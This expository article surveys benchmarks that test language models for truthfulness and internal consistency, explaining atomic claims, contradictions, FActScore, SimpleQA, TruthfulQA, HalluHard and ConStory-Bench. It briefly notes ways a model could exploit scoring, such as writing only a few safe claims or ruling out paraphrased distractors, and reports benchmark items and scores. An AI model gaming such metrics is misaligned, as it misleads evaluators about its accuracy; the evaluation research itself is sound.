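# Benchmarks for consistency across multiple claims in language model outputs

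## Claims, contradictions and consistent sets

A language model can make dozens of claims in a single answer. A truthfulness benchmark is a standard test that scores those claims, or whole answers, against what is true in the world. A consistency benchmark tests whether the claims can all be true together. Some researchers check each claim alone, some search a text for contradictory pairs, some judge the whole set of claims at once, and others put related questions to a model and compare the answers. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found that there is no commonly agreed definition of consistency and that some definitions contradict each other.

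### An impossible company profile

Take an invented profile of the kind a model might write:

> Norvane Instruments makes flow sensors for water utilities and employs 140 people. Ines Hallam founded the company in 2009, at the age of 24, and still runs it. She was born in Leeds in 1979 and trained as a chemist.

Each sentence sounds plausible. But someone born in 1979 was 29 or 30 in 2009, so Hallam cannot have been 24.

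A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false and that a person or program extracts from a model's output. The second sentence of the profile contains several claims, so checking them individually requires splitting it into *atomic claims*, each with a single piece of information. The profile contains nine: the product, the headcount, the founder, the founding year, Hallam's age at the founding, the fact that she still runs the company, her birthplace, her birth year and her training. Someone else might count ten by separating the sensors from the utilities. Splitting requires care because a claim can lose necessary context. If one claim becomes only "Hallam was 24", with no mention of the founding, the problem disappears, since that is true of anyone who has reached that age.

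A set of claims has *joint consistency* if all of its members could be true together. *Other logical notions*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's free textbook, calls sentences "jointly possible" if and only if there is a case in which they are all true, where a case is any conceivable scenario. One of its examples describes a wild animal park with at least four giraffes, exactly seven gorillas and no more than two Martians, where every giraffe is a Martian. These four sentences cannot all be true, because the giraffes alone would make at least four Martians. The sentence about gorillas plays no part in the conflict, and adding more claims to a set that already contains a conflict never makes the set consistent.

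A *contradiction* is a group of two or more claims that cannot all be true under any circumstances. A single sentence can also contradict itself, as in the textbook's example of a three-story building that is two stories tall, but splitting the sentence into atomic claims produces an ordinary contradiction between two claims.

Only three of the nine claims in the Norvane profile conflict: the founding year, the age at the founding and the birth year. They form a *minimal inconsistent subset*, a set of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed. The idea comes from the study of logical formulas, where such a set is called "minimally unsatisfiable"; *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs* (2026) gives the standard definition. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) apply it to ordinary language in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language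 Claim Sets*. They require every smaller subset to be consistent, which is equivalent because removing claims from a consistent set cannot create a conflict.

Without the birth year, the other two claims imply that Hallam was born in 1984 or 1985. Without the founding year, they imply that she started the company in 2003 or 2004. Without the age, she was a few years older when she began. Any two of the three claims are therefore compatible, and a checker who compares the profile's claims two at a time finds nothing wrong. This is a general limit of comparing pairs, as He and colleagues prove. The subset shows where the conflict lies but not which claim is wrong. A minimal inconsistent subset also need not be the smallest one in the text. If the profile also gave a current headcount of 90, that figure and the 140 would form a second minimal inconsistent subset, with two members.

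### Consistency, truth, faithfulness and honesty

If every claim in a text is true on a single reading of its words, the text is consistent, because the actual world is a scenario in which all the claims hold. A consistent text can still be false. Changing Hallam's birth year to 1985 would make the profile consistent, but none of its nine claims would be true, because Norvane and Hallam are invented. The single reading matters because two true sentences about different women called Ines Hallam can appear to conflict.

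If a text contains an inconsistency, a tester can conclude that at least one of its claims is false without consulting an outside source. If it contains two conflicts that share no claim, at least two claims are false. A consistent text may still contain false claims. Novikova and colleagues make the corresponding point about models: a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong.

Truthfulness and consistency are most distinct in fiction. An invented story gives a truthfulness benchmark little to score, but it can still contradict itself, for example if a heroine's eyes change colour between chapters without explanation. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts that call for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, gave them to a range of models and counted the places where a story contradicted its own facts, characters or rules.

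Faithfulness is agreement with a source document. Suppose that Norvane's brochure contains the impossible dates. A faithful summary will repeat them and so be inconsistent, and correcting the birth year to make the summary consistent would make it unfaithful. The two terms are easy to confuse because researchers who work on automatic summaries often call faithfulness to the source "factual consistency", as Novikova and colleagues note.

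Honesty is saying what one believes. A founder who is confused about dates can sincerely give ones that contradict each other, and a careful liar can avoid contradictions. Tests of honesty therefore need some evidence of what a model believes, in addition to checking whether its claims agree.

### Which claims have to agree

A consistency test needs a *scope*, the set of claims that it requires to be consistent. Nobody expects everything a model has ever written to be consistent, since models write stories, play characters and argue both sides of a question on request. The definition by He and colleagues divides a collection of claims into scopes, for instance all the passages that a search system retrieved for one query, and requires consistency within each.

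The narrowest scope in common use is a single output. Li and colleagues use it for their stories, and it is the natural choice for the Norvane profile.

The scope can also widen to include the turns of a conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play a patient, a student or a chat partner, and used three separate measures of consistency. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with every earlier line by the same speaker. A single contradiction reduces that line's score to zero, and the final score is the average over all lines after the first. If a speaker has ten lines and one of them contradicts an earlier line, the score is 8/9. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each line with the character description the model received at the start, which is closer to faithfulness, with the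 description as the source. For the third measure, a model answers diagnostic questions about the character based on the dialogue so far, and a judge compares its answers with those the description supports. This measure is meant to catch drift that isn't apparent in any single line, as when a patient with social anxiety gradually warms to large parties.

Contradictions between turns can be hard to spot. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a generator of test conversations with *planted contradictions*, which are inserted on purpose so that the right answer is known. The model that plays the assistant must shift a qualifier, change the emphasis or state something whose implications clash with an earlier, correct turn, and it may not use the obvious reversal of a word.

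The scope can also be a group of separate answers to related questions. For example, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether carbon dioxide increases the polar bear population should not also answer "yes" when asked whether carbon dioxide decreases it. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, take this example from Tandon et al. (2019) and treat each question and its answer as one statement. The simplest related question is a paraphrase of the original. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average across the models tested, 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers when only the phrasing changed.

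Similarity between repeated answers to the same prompt is different from consistency between claims, and is better called *run-to-run agreement*. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) measures what it calls "internal consistency" by running one prompt eight times on the same paper and scoring how similar the answers are. The score is cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are after a program has converted them into lists of numbers. Factual questions scored 0.921, and questions that ask for justifications scored 0.551. These scores don't measure whether any answers conflict. Two different justifications can both be right, and two answers that differ only in a birth year can be very similar but incompatible. Eight identical copies of the Norvane profile would agree perfectly, even though none of them could be true. Novikova and colleagues also caution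 that testers who use a high sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent, may create much of the variation they find.

The term "self-consistency" adds to the confusion because it also names a method for improving answers. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as generating several answers to one question and choosing the final one by majority vote. The vote treats agreement between samples as a sign of correctness, but it does not check whether the claims within the winning answer are consistent with each other. If four samples out of five contained Norvane's impossible dates, the vote would keep them. The paper's own term, "internal consistency", also refers to agreement between samples, which it examines in the model's finished text, its choice of words and its internal activity.

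### Two tools for detecting conflicts

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of labelling whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Researchers train models for this on large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs, then apply the models to other tasks such as fact-checking. The standard task covers two sentences at a time, but Song and colleagues propose an extension in which the model labels a whole set of sentences as consistent or inconsistent.

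An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade outputs, here by checking whether claims conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues give the judge two texts, and it returns 1 if they are consistent or 0 if they are not. The judge used by He and colleagues takes a group of claims of any size. They treat its verdicts as noisy because these can vary between runs, depend on the prompt's format and get worse as the group grows. A judge's verdict also depends on how its prompt defines consistency. One rubric in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) has the grader score from 0 to 5 how "uniform and steady" a response is in style and content, so a low score may mean a contradiction or only a change of tone.

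### What does not count as a contradiction

"Cannot all be true" is stricter in logic than in everyday use. Annotators in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) learn that Mary cannot be both on vacation in Florida and at the office, working. Logically, both could be true if the office is in Florida and she interrupts her vacation for an afternoon. In *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning use a looser standard from their earlier *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008), under which two passages contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously". A standard like this is hard to avoid for ordinary prose, because many seemingly contradictory pairs are compatible in some far-fetched scenario. The looser standard also allows judgments to depend on background knowledge.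 One of their pairs gives 1989 as the founding year of both Microsoft and its Israeli branch, and only a reader who knows how companies and branches relate will see a contradiction.

Even on the looser standard, claims conflict only if they are about the same thing. A claim that the Johnstown Flood killed more than 2,000 people does not contradict a claim that a ferry sinking killed 100. NLI labels usually assume that both sentences are about the same thing. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, cite a pair in which a race car starts up in front of a crowd and a man drives down a lonely road. All five annotators chose "contradiction", which is right only if both sentences describe the same road. When Chen and colleagues applied a model trained on five such datasets to pairs of claims and retrieved sentences, most of them unrelated,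 about 84% of the contradictions it reported were false. *PropSegmEnt* (2022), a collection of comparisons between whole documents, contains very few contradictions, which it attributes partly to the difficulty of establishing that two claims are about the same thing. It argues for a stricter definition of contradiction where this can't be assumed. The assumption is usually safe within one company profile but needs checking across separate answers.

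Change over time is not a contradiction either. Norvane can employ 140 people in 2022 and 160 in 2025. De Marneffe and colleagues give the case of an explosion in Qana, with more than 50 dead in one text and 78 in another, and note that a rising toll looks contradictory once the dates are gone. (Strictly, 78 is more than 50, so this pair is compatible even without dates.)

A correction withdraws the earlier claim. If a model gives Hallam's birth year as 1979 and three turns later writes that this was an error and the year is 1985, only 1985 belongs in the set. If the model switches to 1985 without acknowledging the error, both claims stay in the set and contradict each other. The line-to-line formula of Abdulhai and colleagues has no term for a withdrawn claim, so the score depends on how the judge treats the admission of error.

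Definitions of contradiction differ most on reported opinions. De Marneffe and colleagues count as contradictory two accounts of a man named de Menezes entering a London subway station. Eyewitnesses said he jumped the turnstile in a padded jacket, while leaked documents suggest he walked in casually in light denim. Counting these as contradictory suits their purpose of alerting analysts to sources that disagree, but it is wrong for testing a model's own claims. A model that attributes each account to its source has made two claims about what the sources contain, and both can be true. The model contradicts itself when it asserts both accounts as fact.

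Claims can also differ in precision without conflict, as "over 100" and "200" do. The instructions in *RankJudge* give a change from "primary factor" to "one of several factors" as an example of a contradiction. But a primary factor is normally one of several, so both statements can be true unless the context rules it out. A careful reader may still object that the later wording plays down the earlier one.

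Lapses of style and plotting also fall outside the definition, though tests often include them. Li and colleagues list 19 error types, which include shifts in style, inconsistent tone and abandoned plot elements as well as conflicting dates and quantities. In one of their examples, a very shy schoolgirl suddenly stands up and boasts to the whole class. Her classmates are surprised, but the two descriptions of her could both be true.

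## The case for checking each claim on its own

A tester who asks only whether each claim is true can skip most of these distinctions, such as whether two sentences describe the same road or whether a death toll rose between reports. Every contradiction contains a false claim, so a checker that always judged individual claims correctly would flag at least one of the conflicting claims. If that checker passed every claim in a text, the text would also be consistent and would not need a separate consistency check.

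Suppose the company in the Norvane profile exists, Hallam was born in 1985, and everything else in the profile is right. A checker with access to a register of births would flag only 1979, whereas a consistency test would leave three claims under suspicion. The checker would also reject invented dates that are consistent with each other, which a consistency test would pass.

The number of checks also grows slowly when each claim is checked on its own. Nine claims need nine checks, but they form 36 pairs and 502 different groups of two or more, any of which could in principle be contradictory. This count somewhat overstates the advantage of single checks, because each one requires a search for outside evidence, whereas the text already contains the material for comparing two claims. Still, a tester who checks claims individually does not need a theory of how they interact.

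The argument for checking each claim on its own assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that there is a truth to check against, so it doesn't apply to most fiction. Researchers have also built two tests, D-FActScore and MontageLie, around texts that mislead as a whole even though each claim passes when checked alone.

### Questions with one right answer

The simplest way to check single claims is to ask for one at a time. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) does this with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions were meant to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model learns because they are common in its training text. One such answer from GPT-3 was that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues drafted questions and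 removed those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

TruthfulQA's standard is literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness separately.

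In the main form of the test, a model writes a full sentence and a person judges it. In the multiple-choice form, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability. If the true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the false ones 0.05 and 0.02, the model scores 0.3.

In 2021 the best model was truthful on 58% of TruthfulQA's questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models generally did worst. Now the most capable models tend to score highest. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) count TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that current models have saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models from better ones.

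Another multiple-choice form had one true option and four or five false ones, and it became common for testers to show a model all the options at once and ask it to choose. Many of the false options were paraphrases of each other, because the creators had originally written them to help graders recognise wrong answers in free text. Only one option was right, so a model could rule out any two that made the same claim without knowing anything about the subject.

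In January 2025 the creators released a binary version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the binary version than on the older one, so they concluded that models had not significantly exploited the flaw. The comparison is rough, because a random guess is right half the time with two options but at most a fifth of the time with five or six. The creators still recommend the binary version because future models may exploit the flaw.

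SimpleQA has no answer options. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. They kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. A question could ask in which city or at which company Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not simply where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that contradicts the reference answer in any way is incorrect, so "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect when the right answer is the footballer Wout Weghorst.

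The overall score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, *a*, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and *b*, the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly:

F = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

On SimpleQA in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 42.7% of all questions and 47.0% of those it attempted, and the harmonic mean of the two gives it a score of 44.8. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this formula encourages a model that scores below 50% to guess whenever it is at least half sure. They suggest an alternative that subtracts a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one, a model must get more than 90% of its attempts right to score above zero.

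Even questions this simple have faulty answer keys. Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3%, partly because reputable sources disagree with each other. Haas and colleagues found further problems, such as 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates and questions whose sources conflicted, and rebalanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on this set, 55.6, without using a search engine.

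Other successors include *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), which covers more than 40 models, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which has a closed-book part where every answer must appear in Wikipedia. Web search makes the original SimpleQA much easier. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on it for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, close to the highest score possible given the errors in the answer key.

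An answer with only one claim cannot contain conflicting claims. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gets short answers right will do equally well in long responses with many facts.

### Splitting and checking long answers

For long answers, the standard method is to split the text into atomic claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies, with Wikipedia as the knowledge source. Their measure is one of factual precision, the share of an output's atomic claims that a knowledge source supports. For a single response *y*,

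f(*y*) = supported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over all the prompts that it did not decline to answer.

Suppose a model writes a biography containing ten claims, of which Wikipedia supports seven, contradicts two and does not mention one. The biography scores 7/10, because claims that Wikipedia does not mention count as unsupported, as do those it contradicts. If the model's second biography has four supported claims out of five and the model declines to write a third, its FActScore is the average of 0.7 and 0.8, or 75%. Pooling the claims would give 11/15, about 73%, but FActScore gives each biography equal weight regardless of length.

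In 2023, Min and colleagues prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people. One group of annotators corrected a language model's draft list of atomic claims, and another group looked up each claim. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to label each claim true or false. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

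That closeness applies to average scores. ChatGPT, the better judge of individual claims, accepted too many unsupported ones, which inflated the overall score. A weaker judge combined with a second method came closer to the human average because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections tended to cancel out. Such errors are tolerable when ranking models, but the argument that checking each claim on its own catches every contradiction depends on getting the individual verdicts right.

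FActScore's formula rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates for an open-source version of the metric. They are that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. FActScore therefore relies on Wikipedia being consistent, although it doesn't test the model for consistency. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and traced one to a conflict within Wikipedia over how many awards a producer had won for a film.

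FActScore also doesn't measure how much a response leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing only a few safe claims. LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers on many topics, comes with a measure called F1@K that corrects for this. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as an extension of the F-score, with recall based on the length that people prefer. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. If K is 100, an answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.1, and scores 0.18. An answer with 80 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones scores 0.8.

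The checker that goes with LongFact is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Fan and colleagues set out its steps:

1. A language model extracts atomic claims from the answer and words each one so that it makes sense alone.
2. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, taking into account the results it already has.
3. A search service returns short snippets from the pages it finds.
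4. After five rounds of searching, the model reasons about the snippets and decides whether they support the claim.

The choice of source seems to matter less than one might expect. *FactAlign* (2024) reports replacing Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. The resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

SAFE's reliance on search snippets is a greater weakness. Fan and colleagues point out that the decisive passage may be in a table or footnote that the search service doesn't return, so SAFE can reject a true claim. They had two postgraduates annotate more than 120 claims about research papers. SAFE matched the human consensus on whether the cited work supported the claim 81.8% of the time, and their own checker, which reads full documents, matched it 87.9% of the time. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.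 These figures come from only ten responses, though annotating them took around ten hours.

### How recent models score

Results for recent models range from almost perfect to poor, depending on the questions. On LongFact, whose topics are well documented online, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated about 1% of claims even without web search, according to a 2025 OpenAI figure cited by Fan and colleagues. Their own benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A claim fails if the cited work doesn't exist, its details are wrong or it doesn't contain what the model attributed to it.

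By this standard, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60.0% of its output without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed on 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. These failures include true claims that the cited paper doesn't support. On research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of cases the source still didn't support the claim.

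In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues judge each answer to a programming question as a whole, because a function that seems not to exist may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. In the other domains, they check only five claims per response to save money. The argument for checking claims individually depends on checking all of them. If an answer has 20 claims and one is false, a random sample of five will miss the false claim three times out of four.

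Narrower tests from 2026 also show that error rates depend on the subject. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often models name software packages that don't exist, which a program can check against a list. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, no better than the 3.59% that an earlier study found for GPT-4 Turbo. *HalluScore* (2026) uses Arabic questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors, and reports factual hallucination rates of 25.15% for GPT-5, the best model tested, and more than 80% for the worst three.

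Later claims also tend to be less accurate. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that precision fell towards the end of a biography, and *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In HalluHard, error rates rose over the turns of a conversation in the domains that require citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first turn reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. These errors can be consistent with each other, so the natural way to find them is to check claims against outside sources.

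### How much depends on the splitting

All claim-level scores depend on how the tester splits the text, so the same biography can receive different scores. In the example with ten claims, seven had support, giving a score of 70%. If the tester puts the two contradicted details into a single claim, nine claims remain and the score rises to 78%. If the tester instead attaches each contradicted detail to a different supported one, only five of eight claims pass and the score falls to 62.5%.

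*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared methods of splitting text into claims, using biographies that 12 models had written for Min and colleagues. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography, and the finest produced 43.5. The average FActScore for the same biographies ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the method.

Most of that spread is due to one method, which relies on a grammatical parser and produced claims such as "Rights are civil". All the others gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%, even though some yielded twice as many claims as others. Scores for individual models varied more. With the coarsest method, InstructGPT scored slightly higher than Alpaca 65B (43.2% to 42.8%), but with the finest it scored lower (40.1% to 44.0%). Comparing models on FActScore therefore requires using the same splitting method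 throughout, and even then a narrow lead may depend on which method is used.

A splitter can also add claims that the text never made, and these then count against the tested model. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's own splitting method, this raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. They compare splitters by how many claims per text remain after this step, and prefer the method with the most.

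Splitting an answer into more claims is not always better, because a claim can lose its context. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) require an atomic claim to be independent of context. Their annotators split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, about ten per answer. The language models they tested reproduced these lists poorly. Even a model they had trained on 350 of the answers reached an F-score of only 66 when near-identical wording counted as a match.

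Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that claims can be "too atomic". In their example, a text credits Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Once the splitter reduces this to the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal, a page about another woman of that name can appear to confirm it. The remedy is to restore just enough detail to identify her, such as "the Swedish footballer".

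Restoring too much context to a claim makes errors harder to locate. If "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim about a *compilation* album, a source that confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation no longer supports it. Gunjal and Durrett tested for this with artificial evidence that left out one such detail at a time. SAFE's instructions for rewording claims caused the problem in roughly 2% of claims, and a simpler prompt caused it in about 10%, based on their automatic results and manual review combined.

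## The case for searching the text for contradictory pairs

Looking up claims one at a time works only if some source covers them. No reference work records the eye colour of a heroine the model has invented, and few record the wedding date of a minor athlete. A benchmark can avoid this problem by having a model write at length and counting the places where it contradicts itself. Both sides of a contradiction come from the model, so the tester needs no answer key and can report each error by quoting the two passages for a reader to compare.

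A search for contradictory pairs still misses any false claim that the model repeats consistently. It also misses conflicts that appear only when three claims are combined, like the one in the Norvane profile.

### Generating the same sentence twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, had four models describe the subjects of 30 Wikipedia articles, from Homer Simpson to a season of Austrian ice hockey. Each model described each subject three times, for a total of 360 descriptions. Their average length ranged from 7 sentences for one model to 12 or 13 for another.

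They then used a small program to reduce each sentence of a description to one or more triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The model that had written the description received the text before that sentence and a triple with its object missing, and wrote a new sentence to fill the gap. In one case, the description said that computer vision researcher William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. Given the opening of the description and the incomplete triple "(He; was born; _)", ChatGPT wrote that he was born in 1960. Wikipedia gives 1957, so both sentences are false.

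Only one of the two sentences appears in the output. The other is an alternative the model generated for the same position, and someone who asked about Freeman would never see it. A description can therefore be internally consistent even if many of its sentences contradict their alternatives. The method can also miss contradictions within a text. It would pass the impossible Norvane profile if the model gave the same dates every time.

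Unlike a measure of run-to-run agreement, the method ignores mere differences in wording. Three members of the research team labelled the pairs by hand, with these results:

| Model | Sentences with a contradictory alternative | Share of these contradictions that online text could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.9% | 20.5% |

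The right-hand column is the best evidence for looking beyond fact-checking. The annotators filled it in by reading the Wikipedia articles on everything the two sentences mentioned, including foreign-language versions where these had more information, and then searching the web. For over a third of ChatGPT's contradictions, they found nothing that would resolve the contradiction. FActScore would count such claims as unsupported, whereas the contradiction shows that at least one of the two is false.

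Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were non-factual in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. That figure probably overestimates how often both were false, because the annotators labelled a sentence non-factual whenever they could find no text to support it.

The contradiction rate depends heavily on how the tester prompts for the alternative sentence. With the incomplete triple, ChatGPT contradicted 17.7% of its sentences. When it had to write questions about the original sentence and answer them, the rate was 10.3%. When it continued the text from the same point, the rate fell to 5.1%, because the new sentence was often about something else. Asking for a rephrasing gave 0.2%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The 17.7% figure is therefore specific to one prompt and doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT's sentences that conflict with something else on the page.

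Access to outside text reduced contradictions but did not eliminate them. On short factual questions, Mündler and colleagues used ChatGPT to look for contradictions in its own answers and flagged 18.2% of those answers. When the model also received retrieved passages, it flagged 12.7%, and a manual check confirmed 83.8% of those flags. The contradictions often arose when the passages were irrelevant or lacked the crucial detail. These models all date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different positions in a text to future work.

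### How ConStory-Bench finds errors in a finished story

ConStory-Bench, the benchmark behind *Lost in Stories*, looks for conflicts between passages that both stand in the output. Li and colleagues took stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, turn each one into a request for a new story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. After removing near-duplicates and weak prompts, they had 2,000:

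- 751 ask for a story from a minimal premise, such as a dog with pancreatitis that has to give up table scraps.
- 432 give the start of a story to continue.
- 422 give an outline to expand, such as a pizza shop manager's late-night delivery in rural Alaska, where he runs into a bull moose.
- 395 fix the beginning and the ending and leave the model to fill in the middle.

The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

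| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Absolute time, duration, simultaneity, effects without a cause, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building and setting | Core rules of the world, social norms, geography |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style |

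A few of these errors involve only one passage. For example, if the plot never returns to a mystery, no other sentence conflicts with it, so the checker's instructions require a second quotation only "if applicable".

The checker, which also runs on o4-mini, has four stages:

1. It scans the story with a separate prompt for each category and extracts passages that might be part of a contradiction.
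2. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records its reasoning, the quotations with their positions in the text, and the type of error.
4. It writes the results in a fixed format that a program can count.

The first stage keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A story with 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs, far too many to check individually. But if the first stage overlooks a passage, that passage is never compared.

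Many of the errors the checker finds are clear. In one story, a character called Dorian has blue eyes, but later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". Others are doubtful, including some that the paper presents as representative. In one, a narrator has been hitching rides since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says he has been doing it for "About six years". The checker treated the first phrase as meaning ten years of hitchhiking. But the phrase puts the start at about 1990, so six years would be correct if the scene is set in 1996. In another, an opera house is a forgotten ruin in one passage and "alive with anticipation" on a certain night in another. If that night is in the past, the building has simply fallen into ruin since.

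Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. The checker treats a contradiction as an error even when the story includes it on purpose, to set up a surprise ending or hold back information. They also limit their claims to English fiction that follows Western conventions.

### Testing the checker

To validate the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted inconsistencies, 200 in each of five categories. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 matched planted ones, for a precision of 88.4% and a recall of 55.0%. It found 35% of the planted style errors and between 57% and 63% of the planted errors in each of the other four categories.

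If the checker misses natural errors at a similar rate, the benchmark's counts are little more than half of what they should be. Models can still be compared fairly as long as the checker misses about the same share of each model's errors. The checker's precision may be slightly higher than measured, because any mistake the Qwen model made by accident counted as a false alarm when the checker reported it.

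Two professional web novelists read the same stories independently and found far fewer of the 1,000 errors: 171 according to the paper's text, or an average of 138.5 according to its table. Li and colleagues conclude that the checker is more reliable than human judgment. But the novelists received one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent less than five minutes on each story, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an attentive reader would find.

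### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories offer more opportunities for error. ConStory-Bench therefore divides the number of errors by the length of the story:

consistency error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

A story of 8,000 words with two errors has a density of 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average density of its stories, and lower is better. This gives extra weight to errors in short stories. Li and colleagues illustrate the metric with five stories that have 6 errors in 32,800 words. They divide total errors by total words to get 1.83, but their own formula averages the five densities, which would give 1.43.

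Dividing by length changes the results a great deal, as these figures from the benchmark show:

| System | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 3.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 4.90 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 | 8.45 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 | 5.45 |
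| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 17.59 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 | 6.94 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories averaged only 1,241 words when the prompts asked for at least 8,000. Per 10,000 words, GPT-4o made about six times as many errors as GPT-5.

Density can't distinguish between two stories without errors, even if one is complete and the other stops after 800 words. Li and colleagues therefore add a second metric, based on a quality score for each story:

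quality = words / (1 + errors)

For each prompt, all the models are ranked by this score, and each model's ranks are then averaged. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500, so it ranks above a 3,000-word story with no errors, which scores 3,000.

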